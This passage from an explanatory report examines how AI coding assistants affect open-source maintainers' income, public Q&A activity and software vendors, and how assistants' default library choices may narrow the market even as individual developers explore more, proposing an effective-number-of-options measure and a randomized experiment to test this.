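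These results follow from assumptions, and no one has tested them as forecasts. The largest losses occur only if maintainers earn nothing from use through AI and have no other income, but many projects have company sponsors, grants or business customers. One of the main values, which measures how easily users switch between packages, comes from a study of video games because no estimate for open-source software was available.

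Some evidence supports this mechanism. Koren and colleagues cite the creator of Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling web pages, who reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people were using it than ever. Tailwind is well known, so popularity doesn't protect a project from this problem. Public discussion has also shrunk. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports 986 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from a peak of 207,000 in March 2014. The decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI can explain only part of it.

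The supply of new software has not collapsed so far. Malo and colleagues found that public software creation rose sharply around early 2025. This fits the first column of the table better than the second, but it doesn't refute the theory, which predicts that the losses come later. Malo and colleagues also cite research by Demirer and colleagues that found more new applications in software marketplaces without a matching rise in total use, so new software may now have more trouble getting noticed, even if it is easier to build.

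Small vendors may face competition from their own customers too. In a 2026 McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build what it needed with coding agents. A vendor can lose business this way even if no rival gains market share.

### Wider individual use and narrower defaults

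The field data and the experiments in which models kept choosing the same tools measure different things, so they can both be true even though they seem to conflict. Suppose ten data analysts each use a different charting library and have never built a website. With an assistant's help, all ten build one, and the assistant always chooses Flask.

Each analyst now uses two libraries instead of one. All ten combinations are new to the analyst, and perhaps nobody had paired those charting libraries with Flask before. Exploration has increased by the measures that Daniotti and colleagues used, yet Flask is the only web framework used for the new websites.

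*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites an experiment that found a similar effect in story writing. ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less varied.

To separate the two effects in software, researchers would need to count choices within each job as well as libraries per developer. A useful measure for each job is the effective number of options:

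N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of new projects that choose option i. Three options with equal shares give an N of 3. Shares of 60%, 20% and 20% give about 2.3, and shares of 90%, 5% and 5% give about 1.2. In the example of the ten analysts, the number of libraries per person doubles, but N for web frameworks is 1, the lowest possible value.

The count should cover only new projects and new dependencies, because imports in older projects mostly repeat past decisions. It should also exclude cases where the developer named the tool. Daniotti and colleagues grouped libraries into 124 broad categories for one of their checks, so their data could provide a first estimate. However, many of those categories probably contain libraries that do different jobs.

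An experiment would give a clearer answer about cause. A company that runs a coding assistant could randomly assign new projects to two versions, one that picks libraries itself and one that asks the developer to choose them before it writes any code. If the first group used more libraries per developer but had a lower N for each job, AI would be broadening individual work while concentrating the market. The experiment would also measure how often developers accept the assistant's choice, which the feedback calculation had to assume.
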